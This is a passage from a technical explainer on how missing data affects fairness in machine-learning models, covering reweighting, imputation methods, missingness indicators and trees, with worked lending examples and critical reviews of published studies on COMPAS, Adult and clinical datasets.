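They then tested the weights on COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute. They removed values from one feature and from the outcome, trained a model on the complete records, and compared its estimated gap with the gap on separate complete data. The average errors over 100 repetitions, in percentage points, were:

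| Mechanism | No weights | Weights from logistic regression | Weights from a support vector machine | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| MAR | 1.5 | 1.2 | 46.5 | 1.1 |
| MNAR | 5.3 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 3.8 |

Weights estimated with logistic regression did well under MAR, but Zhang and Long had used the same kind of model to decide which values to remove. A real auditor would not know the right form of model in advance. Weights from a support vector machine, which can be more flexible, produced an error of 46.5 points, far worse than using no weights. Under MNAR, estimated weights barely helped.

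In another dataset, with gene measurements from 649 patients in an Alzheimer's study, weighting made little difference or increased the error. When Zhang and Long kept the total number of records fixed and made the split between men and women more uneven, the error grew in both datasets.

Even a good estimate of the gap when every value is known may differ from the gap in practice, where the lender has to fill in some applicants' missing incomes.

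### Reweighting instead of deleting

Weights can also change the model if the analyst applies them during training. Bhatti and colleagues describe a method by Wang and Singh (2021) that keeps incomplete records but gives them less influence. The method treats "missing" as an extra category in a column. For each combination of group and outcome, a complete record gets a weight of total records ÷ complete records, and an incomplete one gets complete records ÷ total records.

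In the lender's file, 240 of group B's 300 repayers have an income recorded. Each of them gets a weight of 300 ÷ 240 = 1.25, and the other 60 each get 240 ÷ 300 = 0.8. In group A, where 20 of the 500 repayers have no income recorded, the weights are 1.04 and 0.96. After weighting, the base rates are 48% in group A and 32% in group B. The true rates are 50% and 30%, and deletion would give 53% and 27%. Here the weights overcorrect for deletion and bring the base rates closer together than they really are, which may itself reduce the demographic parity gap.

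Wang and Singh combined the weights with an existing method that reduces discrimination by randomly changing some feature values. They tested the combination on COMPAS, Adult and artificial data. For each of the three mechanisms, they removed values from one categorical column and trained a logistic regression. They measured the ratio of the groups' selection rates and the differences in their error rates.

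In an initial test on artificial data, before any reweighting, removing about 20% of the values lowered the selection ratio by less than 1% under MCAR, about 15% under MAR and almost 25% under MNAR. Accuracy changed by less than 1% in each case, so an analyst who checked only accuracy would have missed these drops. Reweighting had very little effect on fairness under MCAR and helped most under MNAR. Under MAR and MNAR, it offset the harm from missing values with a small effect on accuracy.

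The improvement under MNAR is encouraging because the weights use only group, outcome and completeness, so the analyst does not need to know the missing values. But Bhatti and colleagues note that the paper does not specify how the column was chosen or how each mechanism was generated, so it is hard to know which real datasets the results apply to. Arif Khan and colleagues found only weak evidence that models are less fair under MAR and MNAR than under MCAR, even after deletion. In their experiments, the gap depended much more on how fair the model was when trained on complete data.

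## Filling in missing values

Imputation keeps every record, so it avoids the shifts in base rate that deletion can cause. But the model then makes some decisions using estimated values, and a poor estimate can cause someone to be refused a loan. The effect on the fairness metrics depends on how the imputer chooses each value and whose values are missing.

### How imputers choose a value

Suppose a lender has these six applicants:

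| Applicant | Group | Years in job | Income ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 34 |
| 2 | A | 6 | 50 |
| 3 | A | 10 | 60 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 26 |
| 5 | B | 6 | 40 |
| 6 | B | 7 | missing |

Mean imputation gives applicant 6 the average of the five recorded incomes, $42,000. (In a column of categories, such as type of employer, the analyst uses the mode, the most common category.) Group-specific mean imputation averages only group B's recorded incomes, which gives $33,000.

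Regression imputation fits an equation to the complete records and uses it to predict the missing value. The best-fitting line here, in thousands of dollars, is 22.5 + 3.75 × years in the job, so the prediction for seven years is $48,750. If the equation also includes the group, the prediction falls to $42,900. Nearest-neighbour imputation averages the values from the most similar records. Applicants 2 and 5 are closest in years, and their average is $45,000.

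If the lender approved everyone who earned more than $44,000, applicant 6 would get a loan under nearest-neighbour imputation or the regression without the group, but not under the other three methods.

Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) is for tables in which several columns have missing values:

1. Fill every gap with a placeholder, such as the column's median.
2. Take one column and fit a regression that predicts its recorded values from all the other columns.
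3. Replace that column's placeholders with random draws from around the predictions.
4. Do the same for each remaining column, then repeat the cycle several times.
5. Run the whole procedure again with new random draws to get further completed tables.

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, made ten tables, running ten cycles for each. The differences between the tables show how uncertain the filled-in values are.

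missForest follows a similar cycle but replaces the regression with a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts records with questions such as "more than five years in the job?", and missForest fills in the missing value with the average of the trees' predictions. This can capture patterns that a straight line misses.

*Fairness in Missing Data Imputation* (Zhang and Long, 2021) also reviews neural imputers. GAIN, for example, trains one network to fill in the gaps and a second to distinguish the filled-in values from recorded ones. The first network improves by making its values harder to detect. A denoising autoencoder learns by restoring records that the analyst has deliberately damaged. Matrix completion, an older alternative, approximates the whole table with a few underlying patterns and takes the missing values from that approximation.

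### A fill value near the cut-off

Suppose the lender with 2,000 applicants approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off. Incomes are missing for a random 40% of group B, made up of 120 of its 300 repayers and 280 of its 700 defaulters. Among B's applicants with recorded incomes, the lender approves 126 repayers and 42 defaulters.

If the fill value is just below the cut-off, none of the 400 applicants in group B with missing incomes gets a loan. B's true positive rate (TPR) is then 126 ÷ 300 = 0.42, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 42 ÷ 700 = 0.06. If the fill value is just above the cut-off, all 400 get loans, and the rates are 0.82 and 0.46. Group A's rates stay at 0.80 and 0.20.

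| Group B's missing incomes | B's TPR | B's FPR | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Predictive equality gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None missing | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Filled just below the cut-off | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Filled just above the cut-off | 0.82 | 0.46 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Filled with random recorded incomes from B | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

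Two fill values a dollar apart have almost the same average error, but switching between them here changes the equal opportunity gap by 0.40. An auditor who checked only equal opportunity would prefer the higher value, which nearly closes the gap but results in loans to 280 more people who will default.

The last row shows the result of filling each gap with the income of a randomly chosen member of group B. This keeps B's selection rate at 28%, so the demographic parity gap is correct, but B's repayers now get loans much less often. In all three filled versions, TPR − FPR in group B drops from 0.60 to 0.36, because the filled-in values are unrelated to who repays. An imputer can recover some of the lost information only by using other columns, such as years in the job.

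Using the mean instead of the median could put the fill value on the other side of the cut-off. Of the 1,600 recorded incomes, 42% are above the cut-off, so the median is below it, but a few very high earners could pull the mean above it. The mean of group B's incomes is more likely to be below the cut-off, since only 28% of them exceed it.

Filling in missing values in the training data can also change what the model learns. If 400 people are assigned the same income and 30% of them repay, income will look like a weaker predictor of repayment than it is. A decision tree could learn a rule for that exact income, which would in effect be a rule about people in group B who left their income blank.

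### Unequal imputation error

An imputer can be more accurate for one group than for another even when values are missing completely at random (MCAR) within each group. A theorem in *Fairness without Imputation* gives the size of the difference when the analyst has no other columns to predict from and so fills every gap with the same value, c.

Let p be a group's share of all the missing values, m its mean and v its variance. The average squared error over all the missing values is:

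p_A × [(c − m_A)² + v_A] + p_B × [(c − m_B)² + v_B]

This is smallest when c = p_A × m_A + p_B × m_B. The best fill value is therefore an average of the two group means, weighted by each group's share of the gaps. Substituting it gives each group's error:

error for A = p_B² × (m_A − m_B)² + v_A

error for B = p_A² × (m_A − m_B)² + v_B

Because p_A and p_B add up to 1, the difference simplifies to:

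error for A − error for B = (p_B − p_A) × (m_A − m_B)² + (v_A − v_B)

Suppose incomes average 40 in group B and 50 in group A (in thousands), both variances are 25, and 70% of the missing values are in B. The single fill value that minimises mean squared error is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43. It is 3 away from B's mean and 7 away from A's, so the mean squared error is higher for A, the group with fewer missing values (49 + 25 = 74), than for B (9 + 25 = 34).

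Ordinary mean imputation can do the opposite, because it uses the mean of the recorded values. If each group has 1,000 people, and 700 incomes are missing in B and 300 in A, then most of the recorded incomes come from A, and their mean is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 50 = 47. The errors become 74 for B, which has more missing values, and 34 for A.

Two remedies also follow from the formula. An analyst can collect more data from the group with more missing values, or fill in each group's missing values with that group's mean if that is legal and ethical. In this example, group-specific means reduce both errors to 25. The errors would still differ if one group's incomes were more spread out, since a single value fits a widely spread group badly.

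A second theorem in the same paper covers models whose users fill in missing values differently from the developer. A bank might buy a credit model without learning which mean the developer used. The theorem limits how much this can widen a gap in error rates. The limit is the sum, over the groups, of the share of values missing times the distance (at most 1) between the two sets of filled-in data. In the cut-off example, 40% of B's incomes are missing, so the limit is 0.40, and changing the fill value moves the equal opportunity gap by exactly that much.

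The paper also proves that no imputation method is fair and accurate for every type of model. This is less informative than it sounds, because one of the two model types in the proof ignores the filled-in column, so no fill value could change its predictions.

### When group-specific means backfire

Jeanselme and colleagues show that filling in missing values with each group's own mean, as medical researchers often do, can fail because medical tests are often missing for reasons related to their results. They describe three scenarios. In the first, a disadvantaged group has poorer access to care and so has fewer tests. In the second, doctors follow guidelines designed for other patients. Women with heart failure more often report fatigue, while men more often report chest pain, so guidelines that focus on men's symptoms may lead to fewer heart scans for women. In the third, doctors order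 or record a test only when they expect a notable result. Family doctors, for example, are more likely to record the weight of patients who are underweight or overweight.

The first two scenarios are MAR (missingness depends only on observed data) if the records include the group and the symptoms used to decide whom to test. The third is MNAR (missingness depends on unobserved values).

When a group's gaps all get the same value, its average error is the variance of its missing values plus the squared distance between their mean and the fill value. A group's own mean is therefore the worse choice if its missing values are, on average, closer to the overall mean. Take the incomes from the previous example, with a recorded mean of 40 in B, 50 in A and 47 overall. Suppose that B's higher earners more often leave the box empty, so that B's missing incomes average 46 instead of 40, still with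 a variance of 25:

| Fill value | Errors if B's missing incomes average 40 | Errors if they average 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean (47) | B 74, A 34 | B 26, A 34 |
| Group-specific means (40 and 50) | B 25, A 25 | B 61, A 25 |

In the second case, filling in each group's own mean more than doubles B's error and widens the difference between the groups from 8 to 36. The recorded data are identical in both cases, so the lender cannot tell from its own file which method is better.

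Jeanselme and colleagues then simulated 100,000 people in a majority group and 1,000 in a marginalised one, with two test results each. The disease raised the first result in the majority and the second in the marginalised group. They deleted values of the second result under each scenario, filled them in and trained a logistic regression to detect the disease. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick person above a random healthy one. For the marginalised group, it was:

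| Scenario | Overall mean | Group-specific mean | MICE | MICE with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access to care | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Ill-suited guidelines | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Tests only when doctors expect a result | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The majority's AUC and the overall AUC were both at least 0.97 throughout, so the overall figure hid these differences. Using group membership to fill in missing values helped a great deal in the first scenario and made little difference in the third. In the second, group-specific means cut the marginalised group's imputation error from 0.49 to 0.06, but its AUC still fell, so better estimates of the missing values do not guarantee better predictions.

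The imputation errors reported for the third scenario seem inconsistent with the paper's description of the data. For the marginalised group, the reported error is 0.02 with the overall mean and 0.37 with the group's own mean, which would be a clear case of group-specific means making imputation worse. But the paper describes all the deleted values as above 0.5 and the overall mean as near 0, so the squared errors with the overall mean should have been at least about 0.25. The algebra does not depend on this result.

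The researchers also used real records of 36,296 intensive-care patients from MIMIC III, a public hospital database. The model predicted who would die within a week from up to 67 laboratory tests, and the hospital was assumed to have priority care for the 30% at highest risk. These are the percentages of patients who died but would not have received priority:

| Patients | Overall mean | Group-specific mean | MICE | MICE with group |
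|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.1% | 45.8% | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| Non-black | 36.6% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Publicly insured | 33.6% | 31.0% | 34.8% | 34.4% |
| Privately insured | 43.7% | 59.6% | 42.3% | 51.0% |

Switching from the overall mean to group-specific means moves the equal opportunity gap from −0.10 to 0.11, with priority care as the positive prediction and non-black patients as the privileged group. The AUC hardly changes, either overall (0.745 to 0.744) or among black patients (0.807 to 0.802). Presumably the model still ranks black patients about as well against one another but gives them lower scores relative to everyone else, so fewer reach the shared cut-off. The figures for black patients are imprecise, with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points when the researchers resampled the test data. The insurance results also show that group-specific means can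 harm a group other than the disadvantaged one.

Analysts can't know the imputation error in real data, but they can measure a model's fairness gaps with each of several imputers. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend doing this and reporting how the conclusions change. In a review they cite, only 24% of machine-learning papers on clinical applications analysed how the handling of missing data affected their results.

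### Why errors differ in practice

Zhang and Long tested seven imputers, including MICE, missForest, GAIN and two matrix-completion methods, on COMPAS and two medical datasets. They deleted values in 11 patterns and compared the imputers' average squared error between groups. On COMPAS, nearly every imputer was less accurate for men than for women and for black defendants than for white ones.

Much of that difference may have little to do with the imputers. When half the values in five columns were MCAR, the error for men exceeded the error for women by 0.42 to 0.58, depending on the imputer. Men's missing values were harder to guess because they varied more. Their variance was 0.56 higher than women's, which is the difference that imputing group-specific means would produce. In a set of gene measurements, men's values were again more varied, but Gain and another neural imputer were less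 accurate for women, so those methods seem to have added a difference of their own.

Having more missing values in one group also affected the difference between men and women, though not consistently. With missForest, the difference was 0.51 when half of each group's values were missing, 0.79 when men had 90% missing and women 10%, and 0.35 when women had 90% missing and men 10%. With MICE, the difference fell in both unequal cases, from 0.58 to 0.53 and 0.43 respectively.

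Zhang and Long then trained random forests on the imputed COMPAS data and tested them on complete records. Their equalised odds measure adds the two absolute gaps together, so it can be up to twice the larger gap. With half the values MCAR, the results were:

| Training data | Accuracy | Summed gaps, sex | Summed gaps, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records only | 71% | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| MICE | 68% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
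| missForest | 70% | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Nearest neighbours | 68% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| SoftImpute (matrix completion) | 63% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| OptSpace (matrix completion) | 65% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gain (neural) | 58% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| MisGAN (neural) | 70% | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Zhang and Long call this a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Another possible explanation is that some imputers damaged the data so badly that the model's predictions barely distinguished defendants who reoffended from those who didn't. Predicting that nobody reoffends would be right for a little over half the defendants, not far below the 58% accuracy with Gain. In one of the MAR patterns, training on missForest's output gave summed gaps of 0.00 for both sex and race, but accuracy was 46%, about the same as predicting that everyone reoffends.

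### Training an imputer to make equal errors

Tadayontahmasebi, Jeong and Pedarsani (2025), in *FAIM*, try to equalise imputation errors directly. Their imputer is a neural network that learns to reproduce the recorded values in each row. A second network, the adversary, sees the size of the imputer's errors and tries to guess the person's group from them. If it can, the errors must differ between groups. The imputer therefore pays a penalty whenever the adversary makes a confident guess:

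imputer's loss = error on recorded values + γ × (adversary's guess − 0.5)²

The adversary's guess is a probability between 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero when the adversary is completely unsure. A larger γ puts more weight on equal errors. Each person's group is required for training but not for filling in a new applicant's record.

In the Adult dataset, with 30% of the values in four columns missing completely at random, the method reduced the difference in imputation error between men and women from 0.13 to 0.03. Accuracy fell slightly for numerical values and more noticeably for categorical ones. In newer US census data, where the missing values were concentrated among non-white people, the difference fell from 0.038 to below 0.02 with little loss of accuracy.

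The true error on a missing value is unknown, so during training the adversary instead receives the distance between the imputer's estimate and the group's recorded mean. If the missing values differ systematically from the recorded ones, as in Jeanselme and colleagues' third scenario, equalising this distance across groups may not equalise the true errors.

To test whether fairer imputation leads to fairer predictions, Tadayontahmasebi and colleagues trained classifiers on complete law-school records with an artificial outcome, then removed values only from the test set. As γ increased, the difference in the logistic regression's accuracy between white and non-white people fell from about 0.17 to 0.09, and its F1 score fell from about 0.83 to 0.79. Simply imputing each group's mean also did well.

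This test favoured the method because the artificial outcome depended on the same three columns that lost values. Accuracy gaps also don't reliably indicate TPR and FPR gaps. A theorem in the paper links fairer imputation to fairer predictions for roughly linear models. However, its condition, as printed, compares the imputers' overall errors instead of the differences between groups, which is not enough to guarantee the result. Arif Khan and colleagues found no consistent link in their larger experiments.

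### What the imputer should know, and how faithful it should be

Including the group as an input usually makes estimates more accurate when groups differ and the gaps are MAR, but it can also lead to unequal treatment. In the table of six applicants, the regression that includes the group estimates $42,900 for someone in B with seven years in the job, and $51,300 for someone in A with the same experience. With a cut-off of $44,000, only the applicant from A gets a loan, solely because of their group. Removing the group column from the classifier would not prevent this, because the filled-in incomes already contain its effect.

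Leaving the group out of the imputer also causes problems. The fill value then reflects whichever group has more recorded values, and other columns may still indicate the group. A lender can at least train the classifier with each version of the imputer and compare the gaps and error rates.

Using the true outcome to fill in missing values is harder to justify in a system that makes predictions. It can preserve the relationship between income and repayment in the training data, but the lender does not know whether a new applicant will repay. The training data and new applications would therefore need different imputers, which is the mismatch described above. Using outcomes to fill in the test data is worse, because the resulting accuracy would not carry over to real applicants. If such an imputer put all 120 of B's repayers with missing incomes above the cut-off and all 280 of its defaulters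 with missing incomes below it, B would appear to have a TPR of 0.82 and an FPR of 0.06.

Even an imputer that recovers every missing value perfectly would only return the lender to its original demographic parity gap of 0.22. If group B earns less because of wage discrimination, accurate estimates reproduce the effects of that discrimination. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that imputers based on predictive models can amplify patterns connected with the outcome or the protected group, so they prefer the mean and the mode.

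Filling in missing incomes with plain regression can make income appear more closely tied to group or experience than it is, because the filled-in incomes fall exactly on the fitted line, while recorded incomes scatter around it. MICE reduces this problem by adding random variation to its predictions.

The broader argument for crude imputation is weaker. A single fill value can narrow the gap in selection rates, but it does so by discarding information about individuals, which may harm the members of group B who would repay. In the cut-off example, a difference of one dollar determined whether applicants with missing incomes all got loans or were all refused. A lender that wants to offset past discrimination would do better to estimate the incomes as well as it can and then adjust the model openly, so that an auditor can see the adjustment and its downsides.

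## Using missingness itself as an input

Imputation hides which values were missing, so it loses information if missingness helps predict the outcome. For example, *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* notes that missing survey answers about drinking are often associated with alcoholism because of stigma. A model can use this information if it receives missingness indicators or has its own rule for missing values.

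A public dataset on chronic kidney disease shows how strong the clue can be. It covers 400 people, 250 of them with the disease, and has 24 fields per person. Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, counted the blanks:

| | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of missing fields | 3.63 | 0.69 |
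| People with no missing fields | 17% | 77% |
| Potassium missing | 33% | 3% |
| Red blood cell appearance missing | 57% | 6% |

They then trained two models on the 24 missingness indicators alone. The models had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.88 and were right about 81% to 82% of the time, whereas predicting that everyone has the disease would be right 62.5% of the time. The test results separate these patients almost perfectly, so a model that has them gains little from the indicators. The dataset is also too small to compare protected groups.

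### What imputation can cost

*Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* includes a theorem about how much accuracy imputation can lose when a model must satisfy equalised odds. The theorem measures the clue in the blanks by mutual information:

I(M; Y) = sum over all m and y of P(m, y) × log [P(m, y) ÷ (P(m) × P(y))]

M is the pattern of missing values and Y is the true outcome. The result is zero if M and Y are unrelated, and it grows as M becomes more informative about Y.

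The proof uses an extreme case, which is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a clinic asks 200 people whether they drink every day, and wants to predict who has a drinking disorder:

| | Yes | No | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, disorder | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Group A, no disorder | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Group B, disorder | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Group B, no disorder | 45 | 45 | 0 |

A model that can use the blanks predicts a disorder for exactly the 40 people who gave no answer. It is 100% accurate and its equalised odds gap is zero. If the clinic fills in every blank with "yes", 120 people have a "yes" but only 40 of them have the disorder, so the most accurate model predicts that nobody has it. That model is right for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. Filling in "no" gives the same result.

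The theorem generalises this. For any a below 1/3 and any limit on the equalised odds gap, there is a dataset with I(M; Y) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) in which every imputation method lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least a. In the clinic, a is 0.2 and the mutual information is 0.72 bits. If only 10% of people had the disorder, the mutual information would be 0.47 bits and accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points.

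The theorem shows that such datasets exist, but not that they are typical. It is also a result about accuracy rather than fairness, because the proof does not depend on the fairness constraint. People with the same outcome have the same mix of answers in both groups, so every model satisfies equalised odds, and the clinic would lose the same 20 points if it ignored fairness.

The loss also depends on other people having the fill value. If the clinic filled in "unknown", no information would be lost. Mean imputation can also preserve the information that a numerical value was missing, because few people have exactly the mean value, such as an income of $41,873. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) cites theory showing that a flexible enough model can learn to treat the mean as a code for "missing". With unlimited data, the model then predicts as well as possible under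 any missingness mechanism. The loss from imputation should therefore matter most for simple models, small datasets and columns with few categories.

Le Morvan and Varoquaux also tested missingness indicators on 19 datasets, after deleting 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. The indicators improved predictions, although missingness was unrelated to the outcome. Presumably the indicators let the model put less weight on imputed values. More sophisticated imputation also made less difference when the model had indicators. These were tests of numerical prediction and did not measure fairness.

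### Indicators and their extensions

*Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* presents four ways to pass the pattern of blanks to an existing fairness method. The simplest fills every gap with zero and adds an indicator for each column. A linear model then computes:

score = sum over columns of [w × value × (1 − m) + b × m]

Here m is 1 if the value is missing, w is the column's weight and b is the weight on its indicator. If income (in thousands of dollars) has a weight of 0.05 and its indicator has a weight of 2, a blank adds as much to the score as an income of $40,000. Fitting the model in effect sets the fill value to the one that best predicts the outcome.

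A more flexible version, affinely adaptive classification, also lets a blank in one column change the weights on the others. For instance, years in the job could count for more when income is missing. This requires many more columns. Missing pattern clustering goes further and trains a separate model for each set of similar missingness patterns, provided each set has enough people from every group. For nonlinear models, an algorithm called FairMissBag draws many random samples of the training data, keeping the number of people in each combination of group and outcome the same. It adds missingness indicators, imputes each sample separately and trains a fair model on each. If every model has an equalised odds gap of at most ε, so does a classifier that picks one of them at random for each new person.

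The researchers compared these methods with imputation on COMPAS, Adult and the High School Longitudinal Study, using several existing fairness methods. They measured fairness by the gap in false negative rates, or by the average of the gaps in false negative and false positive rates.

On COMPAS and Adult, where the researchers deleted values themselves, indicators made little difference when the missing values were MCAR or MAR. Indicators helped considerably under MNAR, mainly by raising accuracy, but the MNAR tests favoured them. In COMPAS, for example, the researchers removed the number of prior convictions for 40% of the people who reoffended and 10% of those who did not, so a missing value was itself evidence of reoffending.

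The school data are a better test because they have real missing values. With one fairness method, adding indicators improved results only slightly, and the affine version was the most accurate but less fair. With another, all three linear methods beat imputation. In further tests with four other fairness methods, indicators improved the trade-off between fairness and accuracy for three of them but not for the equalised odds adjustment by Hardt and colleagues. The paper's introduction slightly overstates the results by saying that indicators do "consistently" better than imputation. The paper later recommends that analysts compare the methods on validation data, because none is best everywhere.

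Clustering did very well on artificial data designed to need two different models. But it mostly failed to find more than one cluster on COMPAS and Adult, and on the school data it found an average of between 1.3 and 2.5 clusters.

### Trees with a branch for missing values

A decision tree can handle blanks without any fill value. Under a rule called "missing incorporated in attributes" (MIA), each split sends everyone with a missing value either left or right, whichever gives the better split. A split can also separate missing values from recorded ones. The program XGBoost uses this rule.

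Suppose a tree considers splitting 100 applicants at an income of $40,000:

| Income | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 or less | 12 | 28 |
| Above $40,000 | 24 | 6 |
| Missing | 21 | 9 |

If the blanks join the high earners, that branch has 45 repayers and 15 defaulters. The tree approves everyone in it and refuses everyone in the other, making 15 + 12 = 27 mistakes. If the blanks join the low earners, that branch has 33 repayers and 37 defaulters, and the tree makes 33 + 6 = 39 mistakes. Separating the blanks from everyone else gives 43. The tree therefore sends the blanks to the high-income branch.

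Mean imputation could do worse than MIA. If the mean income were $38,000, all 30 applicants with missing incomes would fall into the low-income branch, and the tree would refuse 21 people who would repay. If most of those 21 were in group B, the equal opportunity gap would widen. But MIA selects splits only for accuracy, and in other data the most accurate split could equally be the one that refuses applicants with missing incomes.

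*Fairness without Imputation* adds fairness to the choice. Its algorithm, Fair MIP Forest, looks for the tree that minimises:

classification error + λ × fairness gap

The gap can be in accuracy, false positive rates or false negative rates, or in a combination of the last two for equalised odds. A larger λ gives the gap more weight. Suppose one tree has an error of 27% and a gap of 0.20, and another has an error of 30% and a gap of 0.05. The first tree is better when λ = 0.1 (0.290 against 0.305), and the second is better when λ = 0.5 (0.325 against 0.370).

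Ordinary decision trees are built one split at a time, but Fair MIP Forest uses mixed-integer programming (the "MIP" in its name) to choose all of a tree's columns, cut-offs, directions for missing values and predictions together. Finding the best possible tree is very slow, so the researchers stopped each search after 60 seconds, trained 30 small trees on different batches of data and took a majority vote. Training still took about half an hour.

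They compared the result with three existing fairness methods, each combined with mean or nearest-neighbour imputation:

| Dataset | Gap measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | False negative rate | Fair MIP Forest was more accurate than every rival at the same gap |
| Adult | False positive rate | A rival, exponentiated gradient with mean imputation, did as well |
| High School Longitudinal Study | False negative rate | Fair MIP Forest was more accurate at larger gaps, but exponentiated gradient reached a smaller gap, close to 0.01 |

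The COMPAS result needs some caution because the researchers tried many patterns of deletion and kept ones that produced large gaps between groups. In the pattern they used, prior convictions were missing for 40% of black defendants and 10% of white ones. That choice suits a study of how to repair such gaps, but the benefit may be smaller where missing values are more evenly spread.

### No imputation for every model

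*Fairness without Imputation* proves that no imputation method is fair and accurate for every type of model, which is another reason not to separate imputation from training. Specifically, for any limits below 0.5 on the error and the fairness gap, there are data and two types of model for which no single imputation method keeps the error and the gap within those limits for both types.

One of the model types in the published proof ignores the filled-in column, so this example uses two that both rely on it. Suppose every repayer leaves the income box blank, and every defaulter reports an income between $20,000 and $60,000. A model that can only approve people above a cut-off needs a fill value over $60,000 to classify everyone correctly, while one that can only approve people below a cut-off needs a fill value under $20,000. No single fill value makes both models perfect.

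Real models are rarely so rigid, but the experiments show a milder form of the problem. On the Adult dataset, exponentiated gradient did clearly better with mean imputation, while another fairness method did slightly better with nearest-neighbour imputation. An analyst should therefore choose the imputer and the model together.

### Blanks as a proxy for group membership

Indicators can reveal a person's protected group, which is the main fairness objection to them. Jeanselme and colleagues cite evidence that education, insurance and distance to a hospital affect how often patients see a doctor, and that family histories are missing more often for black patients. In the school data, a second caregiver's education is missing more often for under-represented minority students than for white and Asian students. If the two groups were the same size, 59% of the students missing this value would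 be under-represented minority students. One such indicator predicts group membership poorly, but a dozen together could predict it well.

Leaving out the indicators does not solve this, because in a flexible model the fill value can itself act as an indicator. It is more useful to keep them, apply a fairness constraint during training and check the gaps with and without the indicators. This requires knowing each person's group, at least in the training data.

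### Penalties for withholding data, and rewards for hiding it

A fairness constraint between protected groups doesn't necessarily protect people who keep their data private. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app. If fitter people are more likely to use it, the insurer can infer that the others are less fit and charge them more, although they never agreed to share anything about their fitness.

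To measure the penalty, Leemann and colleagues made one column optional in each of several datasets. They then compared a model trained without that column to one that used it, with blanks filled in as zeros. On COMPAS, where the optional column was prior convictions, using the column cut the share of people with blanks who got the favourable prediction from 51% to 33%. On Adult, where it was education, the share fell only from 13.9% to 11.4%. The models that used the column were also more accurate for these people, so the penalty was not a statistical mistake. Whether it is wrong depends on whether a model should be allowed to treat a refusal to share information as evidence about the person.

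Leemann and colleagues propose a standard, Protected User Consent, for those who think a model should not use the fact that someone withheld a value. Someone who withholds a value gets the best prediction for all people with the same other features, including those who disclosed theirs. The method adds a copy of each complete training record with the optional value removed. Suppose three customers live in the same state and have the same plan. Two share their fitness scores and cost the insurer $3,000 and $5,000, and the third withholds the score and costs $64,000. An ordinary model would predict $64,000 for the next person who withholds. With the two extra copies, it predicts the average of all three, $24,000.

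On COMPAS, this removed almost the entire penalty but made the model somewhat less accurate. In a version of the test where people shared the value only if it helped them, the error was 36.7% for the unrestricted model, 40.9% for the model with the protection and 42.9% for a model without the column.

The opposite problem arises when people do better by leaving a value blank than by reporting it. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, consider US college applicants who take both of the main admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better score. The college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one test. If it accepts people who report only a high ACT score, it will also accept people with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, who can leave out the SAT.

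Krishnaswamy and colleagues designed classifiers that remove the incentive to hide data, in which reporting another value can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. One is a logistic regression in which every reported value is positive and has a positive weight, so a blank never scores higher than a real answer. However, these classifiers may disadvantage people who have nothing to report. If fewer people in group B can afford a second test, such a classifier could lower B's true positive rate even though nobody is hiding anything.

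### When collection practice changes

Missingness remains a useful predictor only as long as people collect data in the same way. If a hospital began to test everyone's potassium, a missing result would no longer be much help in predicting kidney disease, and a model that relied on it would make worse predictions. Yang and Zhao warn that the pattern in their data is unlikely to hold in places that order tests differently. Such a missingness shift may also affect one group more than another, for instance if a new clinic gives group B better access to tests.

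One response is to make the model depend less on columns that are often blank. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) presents a way to train decision trees that penalises them whenever a prediction relies on a missing value. A lender's tree might first split on years in the job, which the lender has for everyone, and split on income only in branches where most people have reported it. A larger penalty reduces this reliance further but may lower accuracy. The penalty does not account for protected groups, so the lender would still have to check the fairness gaps separately.

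## Measuring the gaps on incomplete test data

Before measuring a model's fairness gaps, an auditor has to decide how to handle missing values in the test data. The auditor can fill them in, delete the incomplete records or, if the values were removed on purpose for an experiment, use the complete originals. The same model can have very different gaps on these test sets.

### Complete, reduced and imputed test sets

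In the earlier example, incomes were missing for a random 40% of group B, and the lender filled in a figure just below its cut-off and so refused all of these applicants. An auditor's results would depend on the test set:

| Test set | B's TPR | B's FPR | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Predictive equality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete originals | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
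| Incomplete records deleted | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Missing incomes filled in | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

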